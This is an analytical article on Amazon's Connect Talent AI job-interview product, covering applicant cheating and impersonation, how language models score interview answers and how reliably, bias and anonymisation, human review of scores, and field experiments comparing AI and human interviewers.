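An applicant can cheat by having AI write the answers. A second phone can pick up the question and, within seconds, display a reply for the applicant to read in a natural voice. Because Connect Talent's interview is by voice, nobody sees the applicant's eyes moving across a screen, and a short silence while the answer appears sounds the same as a pause for thought.

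The interview's design makes some of this easier. Complete, well-ordered answers score well on a rubric with specific criteria, and language models write such answers easily. The sofa question is especially vulnerable because a model can list the address, the neighbour and the carrier without knowing anything about the applicant. Questions about the applicant's past require an invented story, but a model can write that too. Because all applicants get the same main questions and can interview at any hour, the first can pass the questions on to the rest.

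Follow-up questions help expose answers prepared in advance. For example, an applicant who memorised a story about an angry customer may struggle to say what the customer had ordered. Follow-up questions help much less when an applicant is getting live assistance through a second phone, because the phone picks up those questions too. A stronger test is for a person to repeat one or two questions face to face with applicants who reach the final stage and compare their answers with the transcript.

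An applicant can also have someone else take the interview. SHRM's *Hiring in the Age of AI Imposters*, a webinar notice from the American association for HR professionals, warns that deepfake interviews, invented applicants and impersonators now pass through hiring systems "at scale". The notice gives no figures and promotes a session on identity checks, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The risk depends on the job. A warehouse worker has to turn up in person, and a manager may soon notice that the new employee can't do what the interview suggested they could. A call-centre employee who works from home could go undetected for longer.

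Vendors of other hiring software document several countermeasures against cheating. Talview, which sells interview software, alerts human interviewers when an applicant switches browser tabs or leaves the interview window for more than 30 seconds. It advises interviewers to note the alert and, if the alerts continue, remind the applicant to stay on the page. The alerts catch applicants who look up answers on the same device, but not those who use a second phone.

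Greenhouse's *Real Talent instructions* explain how employers can also require identity verification through an outside company, CLEAR, in applications to chosen offices or departments. Someone else could still take the interview unless the employer repeats the check at the start of the call.

Neither the preview FAQs nor the AWS product page for Connect Talent described an identity check or a way to detect AI-written answers. The product keeps recordings and a log of every interaction, which an employer could use to investigate suspected cheating. Its anonymised dashboard makes it harder to notice that someone else took the interview for an applicant, because a recruiter who sees no name or CV has little to compare the voice with. An employer could keep the scores anonymous until it has a shortlist, then check each shortlisted applicant's identity and have someone who has heard the recording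 speak to them before making an offer.

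## How answers become scores and a recruiter decides

After the interview, AI agents score each competency against the rubric and cite evidence from the conversation for every score. Amazon describes this as happening overnight, with a brief ready for the recruiter the next morning. A screenshot in TechTarget shows the interview results in a chat window.

Suppose an applicant answers the furniture shop's lamp question with "I'd tell him it's thirty days, but he was in hospital, so I'd ask my team leader about an exception." The brief might show a 5 for working within rules, along with that sentence and a note that the applicant explained the limit, took the reason seriously and promised nothing. A recruiter who disagrees can at least see which words the score is based on.

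### How a language model scores an answer

AWS has not published Connect Talent's scoring method. The AWS service terms, which ConductAtlas reproduces, list the product among services that may include generative AI features powered by Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for running AI models. So a language model probably does the scoring.

The sister product, Connect Customer, gives some idea of how Connect Talent may score answers. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now uses generative AI to automatically evaluate self-service interactions* (2026), managers write criteria in ordinary language, such as whether the AI agent resolved all of the customer's issues. Generative AI then helps assess each conversation and gives its reasoning, with references to the transcript.

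Usually, software sends the model the question, the rubric, the applicant's answer and instructions for the output. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. When it reaches the score, it might give a 60% probability to "4", 35% to "3" and 5% to "5". The software can take the most likely score, 4, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, so a second run may give a 3. It can also average the scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 3.7.

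The score depends on the model's written reasons only if the model writes them first. Otherwise, they justify a number it has already produced. Either way, the reasons don't fully record how the model arrived at the score, so AWS overstates when it promises "nothing hidden, everything explainable". A recruiter can check that a quotation is in the transcript and supports the score, but can't tell from the notes whether the applicant's fluent delivery also raised the score.

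HireVue documents a different method. Software from Rev.ai first transcribes the answer. A language model that HireVue has adapted to the competency then turns the text into 768 numbers, and a statistical model turns those numbers into a score. HireVue trained the statistical models to imitate around 60 trained raters, who scored recorded answers on a five-level scale with written descriptions. Two or three raters scored each answer, producing 99,411 ratings across 19 competencies. The models use only the words, not tone of voice or facial expressions.

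HireVue's method should give the same transcript the same score every time, and the company can check each model against human ratings before selling it. But every new competency needs its own set of human ratings. A general language model can apply a newly written rubric, as a product that builds interviews from job descriptions must. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* treats the company's generative features separately from the models that produce candidates' scores.

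Couvillion (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, trained predictive models on data from 636 employees, then used both those models and a language model to score another 103 employees recruited from part-time MBA classes in China. The language model's scores agreed better with other measures of the same competencies, distinguished more clearly between different competencies, and added more to the prediction of outcomes. These results are encouraging for AWS's probable approach, but the 103 employed MBA students are a small group and quite unlike applicants for warehouse work.

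### Agreement with human raters

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), human experts and a language model rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. The experts agreed with each other with a kappa between 0.45 and 0.64, even after several rounds of training, and the model agreed with them about as well. So the model was roughly as good as another expert on a task where experts often disagree.

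*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) found higher agreement in interviews conducted for research rather than hiring. The researchers collected 2,400 human judgments of 100 interview excerpts and compared the median judgment with each model's, using Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.74 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.68. With two reworded versions of the instructions, GPT-5.4's figure fell to 0.71 and 0.67. These drops are small, but they came from wording alone, and Connect Talent's agents write new criteria for every job.

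*Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on transcripts of spoken HR interviews. Its scores for qualities such as fluency, politeness, relevance and grammar came close to the average given by three HR managers. These qualities describe how someone talks more than whether they could do the job, so even an accurate grammar score would be of little use to an employer hiring warehouse pickers.

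*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that this agreement varied greatly, even within single studies, and was stronger when the model had a detailed rubric and sample texts. An employer could write two or three sample answers for each score in the plan, if the software accepts them.

None of these studies tested Connect Talent. A model's agreement with human raters also doesn't show that its scores predict job performance, since a model that copies the raters perfectly will copy their mistakes too.

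### Scoring the same answer twice

The most detailed recent test of repeatability is *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026). Its ten questions and sample answers came from a popular collection of interview advice on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One question, like the one in Amazon's launch image, was about going above and beyond. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rated the answers for a software engineering job on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". Each model rated each answer 10 to 50 times per setting, with randomness set as low as the model allowed, producing 4,600 ratings in total.

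The study measured repeatability with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when repeated ratings of the same answer differ much less than ratings of different answers. The correlation ranged from .16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to .85 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Three of the nine models scored above .75, the usual threshold for good reliability. The paper's abstract and text emphasise the failures and list only one model as passing.

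This correlation can be misleading. GPT-5.4 mini gave nearly every answer the same rating, so even slight changes between repeated ratings lowered its correlation to .34. Gemini 3 Flash reached .73, but all its repeated ratings matched for only 20% of the answers. A buyer should ask AWS for both the correlation and the share of scores that stay the same when answers are rated again.

The models also bunched their ratings in the middle of the scale, with 77.2% at "Leaning Hire" and none at "No Hire". The study treats this as a failure, but it had only one answer per question, all from a collection of recommended answers, and no human ratings for comparison. Most of the ten answers may have been of similar quality. The experiment can't show whether the models would recognise a terrible answer.

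Its evidence that models differ from each other is stronger. GPT-5.4 Pro rated the answer about tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4 mini rated it "Leaning Hire" every time. If AWS replaced the model behind Connect Talent, applicants in November might be scored more strictly than applicants in October, even with the same rubric and pass mark. An employer could check for this by keeping 50 old transcripts and having them scored again after each update, but AWS would have to announce its updates and allow rescoring, and it has not described doing either.

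When two sets of scores are correlated, the shortlists they produce overlap less than the correlation might suggest. The table estimates how many people would appear in both of two top-100 lists, assuming that 1,000 applicants' scores follow a bell curve.

| The two lists compared | Correlation | People on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Two random draws | 0 | 10 |
| HireVue's AI and its expert raters | .69 | about 46 |
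| GPT-5.4, run twice | .75 | about 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, run twice | .85 | about 62 |
| Average of five GPT-5.4 runs, done twice | .94 | about 76 |

HireVue calculated its .69 by averaging across competencies. The GPT figures probably understate consistency in a real applicant pool, because real answers vary more in quality than the ten samples did and are therefore easier to rank. A total over several competencies would also be steadier than a single rating. The last row assumes that errors in separate runs are independent. If they are even partly independent, scoring each transcript five times is an inexpensive way to make scores more consistent. AWS has not said how many times Connect Talent scores an interview.

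### Length and style

Language models can rate an answer higher just because it is longer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* by taking answers that contained a list and adding reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model chose the padded version as better about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9% of the time. Because GPT-4 did so much better, the problem may have shrunk further in newer models. It is still worth testing in spoken interviews, because talkative applicants repeat themselves and a follow-up question makes any answer longer.

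Confidence is another matter of style that can affect scores. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared pairs of interview answers with the same content, one confident and one hedged with phrases such as "I think". Models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth, and rated the hedged versions about 25% lower on average. At the furniture shop, "I think I'd maybe ask my team leader" describes the same action as "I'd ask my team leader" and should get the same score. If some groups of applicants hedge more than others, marking down hedged answers also biases the scores against those groups.

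The shop's rubric offers some protection because it gives points for specific actions, while a rubric that gives points for "strong communication" lets style affect the score more. An employer can test for both problems by writing a good answer, making one longer copy and one hesitant copy, and checking whether all three get the same score.

### What anonymisation can hide

AWS promises to keep applicants anonymous on the recruiter's dashboard. In the September notice that Releasebot reproduces, it also promises anonymity during the AI's evaluation. A recruiter who never sees a name, photograph, address or graduation year can't reject someone because of them.

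A voice is much harder to anonymise. SiliconANGLE lists accent among the biases the dashboard eliminates, but according to AWS's preview FAQs, recruiters can play interview recordings at any time. Anyone who listens will usually hear whether the applicant sounds male or female, young or old, local or foreign. The September notice mentions scores, transcripts and detailed evaluations but not recordings, so AWS may have removed them or just left them out of a short summary.

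Recordings have a legitimate use because they are the only way to check whether a transcript is wrong. The employer could restrict access to recordings by default and, when someone questions a transcript, let a person listen to that recording, preferably someone who has no part in the hiring decision.

Transcripts reveal personal details too. An applicant asked about a difficult customer may mention her husband, her mosque or the thirty years she spent in a department store. Software can delete some of these details, but the thirty years may be the evidence that supports her score. Grammar and word choice can also suggest that someone learned the language as an adult.

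It is unclear what AWS anonymises for the AI. The simplest reading is that the scoring model gets a transcript without a name. In that case it can't react to an accent directly, but it still depends on what the speech recogniser transcribed. HireVue compared transcription systems on interviews and measured word error rates below 10% for Rev.ai and 15–25% for the alternatives, including one from Amazon. HireVue had already chosen Rev.ai when it published the comparison, and Amazon's software may have improved since. The alternatives' error rates were still well above the 5.1% that Amazon's recogniser had with synthetic speech. If AWS also scores the sound of the voice, removing the name hides much less. HireVue rules out such scoring for its own product, and AWS could easily do the same.

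Recruiters also have to learn who the applicants are at some point. During the preview, employers could send the results back to their applicant tracking system, where a recruiter who opens an applicant's record may see a name and CV beside the score. To keep shortlisting anonymous, recruiters therefore need to finish it before they open those records. The employer also needs to store applicants' sex, age and ethnicity where recruiters can't see them, so that it can check whether groups score differently.

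AWS's Pasquale DeMaio told TechTarget that the AI is "less judgmental" than people, but he told SiliconANGLE that "you can never provably remove 100% of bias."

### A thousand interviews and a hundred places

Under the preview terms that ConductAtlas reproduces, Connect Talent "is not intended to serve as the sole basis for employment decisions", and the customer is responsible for reviewing all its output before using it to make one. A neighbouring clause about monitoring for bias was still in AWS's terms on 2 October, after the product became generally available, according to ConductAtlas' *Connect Talent bias monitoring obligation*, so the duty to review may well have continued too.

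Suppose one recruiter has 1,000 completed interviews and 100 places to fill. A typical transcript might have 1,300 words, about 1,000 from the applicant and the rest from the interviewer. At 240 words a minute, a typical silent reading speed, reading it takes between five and six minutes. Comparing it with the scores and writing a note could bring the total to eight minutes.

Reading 1,000 transcripts at eight minutes each takes 133 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work. Playing every recording at 15 minutes each would take about 250 hours, as long as holding the interviews by phone. An employer that took the duty of review literally and read every transcript would therefore save roughly half the conversation time, and most of the promised saving comes from not reading them.

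A recruiter who can spare half the week will read about 150 of the 1,000 transcripts. The recruiter would naturally pick the 150 with the highest scores, so the other 850 applicants are rejected based on scores that nobody has checked. The recruiter decides only which 50 of the top 150 to turn down. Four recruiters working at the same rate could read 600 transcripts in the week, which would still leave 400 unread.

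An employer might make the same cut explicit by setting a threshold, such as passing everyone with at least 11 of the 15 points in the furniture shop's interview. AWS has not said whether Connect Talent can automatically reject people below a threshold or only sorts them for the recruiter, but the result is the same for applicants if nobody reads the transcripts below the threshold.

Coarse scores make thresholds hard to set. If 1,000 applicants got the spread of ratings in *Scale Collapse*, a threshold at "Hire" would pass about 88, and lowering it one step to "Leaning Hire" would pass about 860. Adding up scores for several competencies spreads applicants out more, but many would still tie near the threshold. Given how much scores can change between runs, some applicants just below the threshold would have passed on another attempt.

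HireVue recommends turning off numeric scores and showing recruiters tiers instead, such as top, middle and bottom. This stops a recruiter from reading meaning into the difference between 81 and 82. It can also make the lowest-scoring person in the top tier look much better than the highest-scoring person in the middle tier, even when their scores are nearly equal.

An employer can't easily use later job performance to adjust a threshold, because it has no results for the people it rejected. If everyone hired scored at least 11 points, the records may show that people with 13 do better than people with 11, but they can't show whether people with 9 would have done just as well. To find out, the employer would have to hire a few applicants who scored below the threshold.

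An easier start would be for the recruiter to use 30 of the 150 transcript readings on a random sample of applicants below the threshold. If three of those 30 deserved to go through, the best estimate would be that about 85 of all the rejected applicants did. With so small a sample the estimate is rough, but it would be enough to show that the threshold or the rubric needs attention.

### How often people overrule the AI

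Reading a transcript helps only if the recruiter is prepared to disagree with the score. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations. The recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They also made less effort, apparently because they trusted the AI. Recruiters could therefore supervise Connect Talent less carefully if it became more reliable.

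People also follow recommendations that are plainly unfair. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not making real hiring decisions, so professional recruiters might resist more. But the participants could quickly check a recommendation against the CVs, which is harder with a 1,300-word transcript.

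Overruling a score does not always improve hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, the kind of hiring AWS is aiming at. New employees stayed about 15% longer once the test was in use. Managers could overrule the test, but those who did so more often hired people who left sooner. The study was not a randomised experiment, and staying in a job is only one sign of a good hire. But it suggests that managers often made exceptions because of bias or bad judgment, rather than because they had information the test didn't capture.

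Those companies had a test that demonstrably worked. Nobody outside AWS knows whether Connect Talent's scores work, so an employer can't tell in advance whether its recruiters should defer to them. The quotations offered as evidence may also encourage recruiters to defer, because they make a score look well supported. A recruiter who checks a quotation will find it in the transcript, but that won't show whether the model overlooked a better answer later in the interview.

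The employer could have recruiters score a sample of transcripts before they see the AI's scores, so that their opinions are independent. If the two sets of scores usually agree, that is a reason to check the remaining transcripts less closely. Where they differ, a second person can read the transcript and judge which score is right.

The audit log might help show whether any human review takes place. AWS promises a complete record of every candidate interaction and the reasons for each evaluation, but has not said whether the log also records which transcripts a recruiter opened and for how long. If it does, an employer could count the rejections in which nobody opened the transcript. That count would also matter in Europe, where the law distinguishes real human involvement from a formality.

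## What field experiments show about AI interviews

AWS sells Connect Talent mainly on speed. On launch day, it promised on social media that employers could "hire quality candidates in hours, not weeks" (The Tech Outlook, *Amazon introduces an agentic AI hiring solution*, 2026). Pasquale DeMaio told SiliconANGLE that hiring cycles could shrink from "a week or weeks" to "a day", which he called a "5x, 10x improvement" in the time it takes to make an offer. In its FAQs, AWS claims only that candidates can go from application to offer "in days".

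These claims don't quite agree. An employer that now takes two weeks to make an offer would take about one and a half to three days if it became five to ten times faster, which fits the FAQs but not the slogan. Cutting two weeks to eight hours would require it to be about 40 times faster. An applicant could well finish the interview within hours of applying, but a recruiter still has to read the brief and decide, and Amazon says the brief is ready the next morning.

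AWS has not published data to support any of these figures or said which slow employers it had in mind. SiliconANGLE lists the measures that matter for the product, including time to fill a job, offers within a day and retention, but gives no results for them. There appear to be no customer-reported results or independent studies of the product.

The available evidence therefore concerns other companies' AI interviewers. Some of it is good.

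### An experiment with 67,000 applications

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) compared AI and human interviewers using applicants for real jobs. The two economists worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that is part of the outsourcing group Teleperformance. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, most paying $280 to $435 a month.

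PSG received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review that reports figures from the latest version of the paper, puts the number of eligible applications at 67,056. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 53,660 of these to either a human recruiter or a voice agent called Anna AI. The remaining applicants could choose their interviewer. Random assignment should have made the first two groups similar in ability and motivation, so any sizeable difference in their results should come from the interviews.

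An earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), describes the procedure. Anna was a chain of separate programs rather than a single speech-to-speech model. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Anna and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, which began with eligibility, moved on to career goals, experience and education, and ended with job details and the applicant's questions. Both could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

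A human recruiter made every hiring decision after reviewing the applicant's interview and test, and the applicants knew a human would decide. So the experiment tested AI interviewing but not AI scoring, which is half of what Connect Talent does.

In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants got an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%, or about 100 extra offers for every 10,000 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 18% more likely to still be in it a month later. These comparisons cover everyone assigned to each group, including people who refused to talk to Anna.

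Job starts and one-month retention both rose by 18% among all applicants, so the share of starters who lasted a month must have been about the same in both groups. The rise in retention therefore doesn't mean that employees hired after an AI interview stayed longer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who started the job after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. In the 2025 paper, that 6% applies to everyone who had accepted an offer, and job starts in that group also rose by 6%.

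Jabarian reported in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (2026) that the AI group's advantage in retention lasted for up to four months. However, departures after the first 30 days did not differ between the groups, and 40% of people in each group left voluntarily. Amazon blames early departures on poor job fit and presents Connect Talent as a remedy. In this experiment, AI interviews gave the employer more staff but did not make those who started any less likely to leave.

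Recruiters probably did not make the extra offers by lowering their standard. If those offers had gone to weak applicants, more of them should have failed onboarding and training or done the job badly. Instead, a larger share of those who accepted an offer started work, and the latest version of the paper reports no decline in productivity. PSG had probably been turning away some suitable people after human interviews.

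Its recruiters did not expect this. According to Chicago Booth, about 60% of those surveyed predicted that AI interviews would be lower quality, and about half predicted worse retention.

### How applicants reacted

Applicants in the two groups accepted offers at similar rates and were about equally likely to recommend the firm to a friend. They gave similar ratings for stress, comfort and the quality of the follow-up questions, though they found Anna significantly less natural. In the same survey, 3.30% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of the human group. These figures measure perceived discrimination, and an interview can disadvantage a group without its members noticing.

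About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and Anna had technical problems in 7% of interviews. At the same rates, an employer with 3,000 applicants would have about 150 refusals and 210 interviews with technical problems. The gains in hiring already take these failures into account.

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Chicago Booth suggests they may have thought it fairer, preferred a more standardised interview or found it more convenient. Convenience probably explains a good part of the result. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that applicants could book an AI interview sooner, so many of the 78% may have wanted an earlier interview and not cared much who conducted it.

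Applicants who chose the AI scored lower on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a recruiter. Jabarian has since studied this kind of self-selection with Pëllumb Reshidi. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that applicants choose strategically, so their choice gives the employer information about them. An employer that offers both kinds of interview can't judge the AI by comparing the two groups of hires, because different kinds of people will have chosen each interview.

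eWeek also adds the only field evidence here on Amazon's main claim. Applicants got their interviews sooner, but recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own. That makes sense, since a recruiter who held the interview already knows what the applicant said. Still, some of the time saved on interviewing came back as reading, and a promise of faster offers has to allow for it.

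### Why the AI group did better

Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is consistency. Recruiters had to cover 14 topics, but people get tired, run short of time or drift into conversation. Anna varied less from one interview to the next while still responding to what each applicant said. The latest version of the paper calls this combination "controlled variance". If every applicant gets a similar chance to show what they can do, the differences between transcripts depend more on the applicants and less on how tired or rushed the interviewer was.

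The transcripts partly support this. AI interviews covered more topics on average, and 42% of them counted as comprehensive, compared with 39% of the human ones. They also had more exchange between the two speakers, which was associated with higher offer rates in the human interviews. Applicant questions and short listening sounds such as "mm-hm" were associated with lower offer rates, and the AI interviews had fewer of both.

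This is weaker evidence than the result it is meant to explain. The researchers randomised the interviewer but not how thorough the interview was, so they can't be sure that thoroughness produced the extra offers. The gap between 39% and 42% is also small. Well over half of Anna's interviews fell short of comprehensive, even though the agent had the guide and was under no time pressure.

Part of the gain may have come from a change in the recruiters' role. Recruiters in the human group reviewed only interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group reviewed interviews in which they had taken no part. The experiment therefore changed both who asked the questions and whether the same person assessed the answers. A recruiter who sat through an awkward call may mark the applicant down for the awkwardness, while someone reading the transcript later might not. Recruiters did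 give AI-interviewed applicants higher scores, and when deciding on offers they put less weight on those scores and more on the language test. An employer might get some of the same benefit without AI by having one recruiter conduct the interview and another assess it.

The higher scores came from applicants moving from the low range to the middle. The share with high scores did not change. This will matter to employers that have far more applicants than jobs and hire only the top scorers.

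Jabarian and Henkel registered the study in advance. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. The funders included a Google Cloud research programme. After completing the study, Jabarian took an unpaid position as PSG's chief AI economist and renewed the research partnership for five years. These ties are not a reason to dismiss the results, but a replication at a company with no ties to the researchers would be welcome.

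### AI interviews compared with CVs

Many employers only read applications at that stage, so an AI interview would not replace a human one. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested what an AI interview adds to a CV. The study used a system from the recruitment platform micro1, which resembles Connect Talent more closely than Anna does. The micro1 system derives a list of skills from the job description, asks about each one with follow-up questions, and gives recruiters a report that rates the applicant on each skill.

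In the first experiment, researchers advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. They then randomly divided these people between two groups of recruiters. One group saw the CV and a computer-generated match score, while the other also saw the interview report. A hiring manager interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiter had chosen whom. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

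The other experiment tested a whole hiring process for a junior engineering job with 34,493 applicants. The process was partly the same, but this time only applicants in the AI group were invited to the AI interview, and recruiters worked under the usual pressure of thousands of applications. Shortlisted candidates from the AI group passed the final interview at a rate 20 percentage points higher than those from the other group.

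Both gains are large but imprecise, because few candidates reached the final interview. Given the margin of error, the first gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points, and the second result could be anywhere from a 3-point loss to a 43-point gain. Both experiments found a gain, which makes the result somewhat more credible. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

Part of the gain fairly clearly comes from catching people who claim to know a programming language and don't. In the larger experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the interview got the lowest possible rating from the AI on a required skill they had listed on their CV. An independent expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96.1% of judgments about whether the candidate had any proficiency. It is harder to see an equivalent benefit for shelf stackers, whose CVs contain few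 claims of that kind.

The study also measured how candidates did in a human interview, not how they performed in the job, so a candidate who is good at interviews would do well in both the AI interview and the human one. Aka and colleagues did not compare the AI with a human interviewer at the screening stage. Their results are a good argument for asking applicants some questions before shortlisting them, but don't settle whether an AI or a person should ask the questions. They also mention that recruiters typically don't open the link to the recording and transcript, which Connect Talent recruiters are supposed to check.

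Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, recruited for three kinds of technology job in the United States and had both professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score recorded interviews. A year later, they looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job and how senior it was. This is encouraging for automated scoring in general, but the tool was not Connect Talent's, and success anywhere in the labour market is a looser test than performance in a particular job.

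### Applicants who drop out

In Aka and colleagues' experiment, about 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes, did not complete it. Some would have skipped any task of that length, but we don't know how many because the experiment had no comparison group with an equally long human interview.

Avery and colleagues can separate the two effects better. They randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview with a person, or no interview. About 85% continued with their application when there was no interview, compared with 68% for a live interview and 40% for a recorded one. In a recorded interview, applicants answer set questions with nobody responding, which is less inviting than talking to a voice agent. The figure for live interviews is approximate because that group had only 94 people. But interviews clearly put applicants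 off, and recorded ones put off many more.

The recorded format deterred the most qualified applicants in particular, and women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the interview. In a separate survey experiment, participants assumed that an employer would invite more people to a recorded interview, so they thought their own chances were worse. They also considered the process less fair. An online experiment by Irlenbusch found a similar pattern with AI assessment. Women who disliked competition received the AI's best evaluations of any group but applied least often.

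Aka and colleagues' more reassuring interpretation is that most of their dropouts were probably just less interested in changing jobs. Five months later, 16% of those who had skipped the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who took it and failed and 23% of those who took it and passed. If the dropouts had been the strongest candidates, more of them should have found new jobs. Each account may be right for the applicants it describes, and an employer can check which applies by comparing the applications of people who finish the interview with those of people who don't.

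In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI would match people with employers than when they said a person would. The experiment studied matching rather than interviews, but it measured people's actual behavior.

### What applicants say in surveys

Surveys seem less favorable to AI interviews than the Philippine experiment. In November 2026, the technology site TechRadar published Cawley's *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (2026). The headline may be based on a survey by the career services company Careerminds UK, which covered only people in full-time work. The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026) reported that survey four days after TechRadar's article, but nothing confirms that the two are connected.

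Careerminds asked 1,000 British workers how they would react to a first interview with an AI. Of these, 69.1% had reservations, which the company summarises as unease. This group consists of 33.4% who would go ahead but feel uncomfortable, 24.5% whose answer would depend on the job or the salary, and 11.2% who would definitely or probably withdraw. "Shunning" would be a strong word for these results, since only the last group expected to drop out.

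In a Greenhouse survey of job seekers, 38% had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and another 12% said they would, according to Fortune (2026). Condia puts the share who had withdrawn at 30%, citing a Greenhouse survey of about 2,950 job seekers in five countries. The 38% and 30% figures may describe different groups of respondents. Fortune also reports that about half of those who completed an AI interview had never heard back or were still waiting, but notes that Greenhouse had no comparison with human interviewers, who also ignore applicants.

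The table puts these results beside the field evidence.

| Source | People | What they did or said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Applicants for customer service jobs, Philippines | Ended an interview because it was with an AI | 5% |
| Aka and colleagues | Applicants for technical jobs | Did not complete a 30–40 minute AI interview | About 75% |
| Avery and colleagues | Applicants for technology jobs, United States | Did not continue to a recorded interview | About 60%, against 15% with no interview |
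| The Global Recruiter | Full-time workers, United Kingdom | Said they would withdraw | 11.2% |
| Fortune | Job seekers | Said they had withdrawn at least once | 38% |

### How both sets of results can be true

Much of the conflict between the two results disappears when unease is separated from refusal. A third of the British workers expected to feel uneasy about an AI interview but not to refuse it. Only 5% of applicants in the Philippines ended their interviews with Anna early, which is close to the 5.5% of British workers who told Careerminds they would definitely withdraw, though the match may be a coincidence.

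Greenhouse's figure is higher partly because it covers a whole job search. If an applicant has a 5% chance of walking out of any one AI interview, the chance of walking out at least once in nine interviews is about 37%. This can't be the full explanation, because few people have had nine AI interviews, and some people refuse them all while others never do. But because the chance of withdrawing at least once grows with each interview, the share of people who have ever withdrawn is a poor guide to how many applicants a given employer will lose.

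The respondents also had different things at stake. Someone with a full-time job loses nothing by refusing an interview, or by telling a survey company that they would. Someone who needs work next month is less free to refuse. This is the most plausible reason that employed people were more reluctant, and it fits Aka and colleagues' finding that applicants who were looking hard for a job were more likely to finish the interview. But for *AI is doing job interviews now*, Burleigh (2025) spoke to unemployed professionals who still refused AI interviews because they found them dehumanising or took them as a sign of a bad employer.

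The two groups also had different alternatives in mind. Careerminds asked workers to imagine an AI in place of a person, while PSG's applicants were choosing between an AI and a person they might have to wait for. A worker could dislike the idea of AI interviews in a survey and still take one that is available tonight.

PSG's applicants also knew that they were talking to an AI and that a recruiter would make the decision, which met a condition that many job seekers set. *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (Human Resources Director, October 2026) reported Greenhouse data from 2,832 job seekers, who were willing to accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules. Fewer of PSG's applicants might have chosen Anna if it had rejected people by itself.

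### From customer service in the Philippines to seasonal hiring

The Philippine experiment is in some ways very relevant to seasonal hiring. It involved entry-level jobs, thousands of applicants and a short structured interview. Its main outcomes were whether people turned up and whether they lasted a month. A retailer hiring in November cares about both, and whether workers would have stayed for two years hardly matters to it if the job ends in January.

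The results should apply best to seasonal contact-centre work, where the job involves the same kind of conversation as the interview. They are much less informative about warehouse work. A more consistent interviewer can draw out how well someone explains a problem, but a picker's employer mainly needs to know whether the person will arrive on time and can keep up with the work. Chicago Booth reports Jabarian's view that voice AI is currently best suited to high-volume, structured roles, which include both jobs, but the experiment tested only contact-centre work.

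The value of an AI interview also depends on what it would replace. If a retailer's recruiters now phone every applicant, the Philippine results are the right comparison, and they favour AI. If the retailer now hires from a short test, as Amazon does for most of its American warehouse jobs, the AI interview is an extra step and the dropout figures matter more. Connect Talent's interview, at 10 to 20 minutes, should put off fewer people than micro1's, at 30 to 40. But if it still reduced the number who continue by a fifth, as live interviews did in Avery and colleagues' experiment, a retailer with 3,000 applicants would lose about 600 of them.

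The value of AI interviews also depends on the number of vacancies. PSG's recruiters made offers to everyone they judged good enough. At the rates in the experiment, 1,000 offers would take about 11,500 human interviews or 10,300 AI ones, which helps an employer that is short of applicants. An employer with 100 places and 1,000 applicants needs to find the best applicants rather than pass more of them, and the AI interviews did not increase the share of applicants with high scores.

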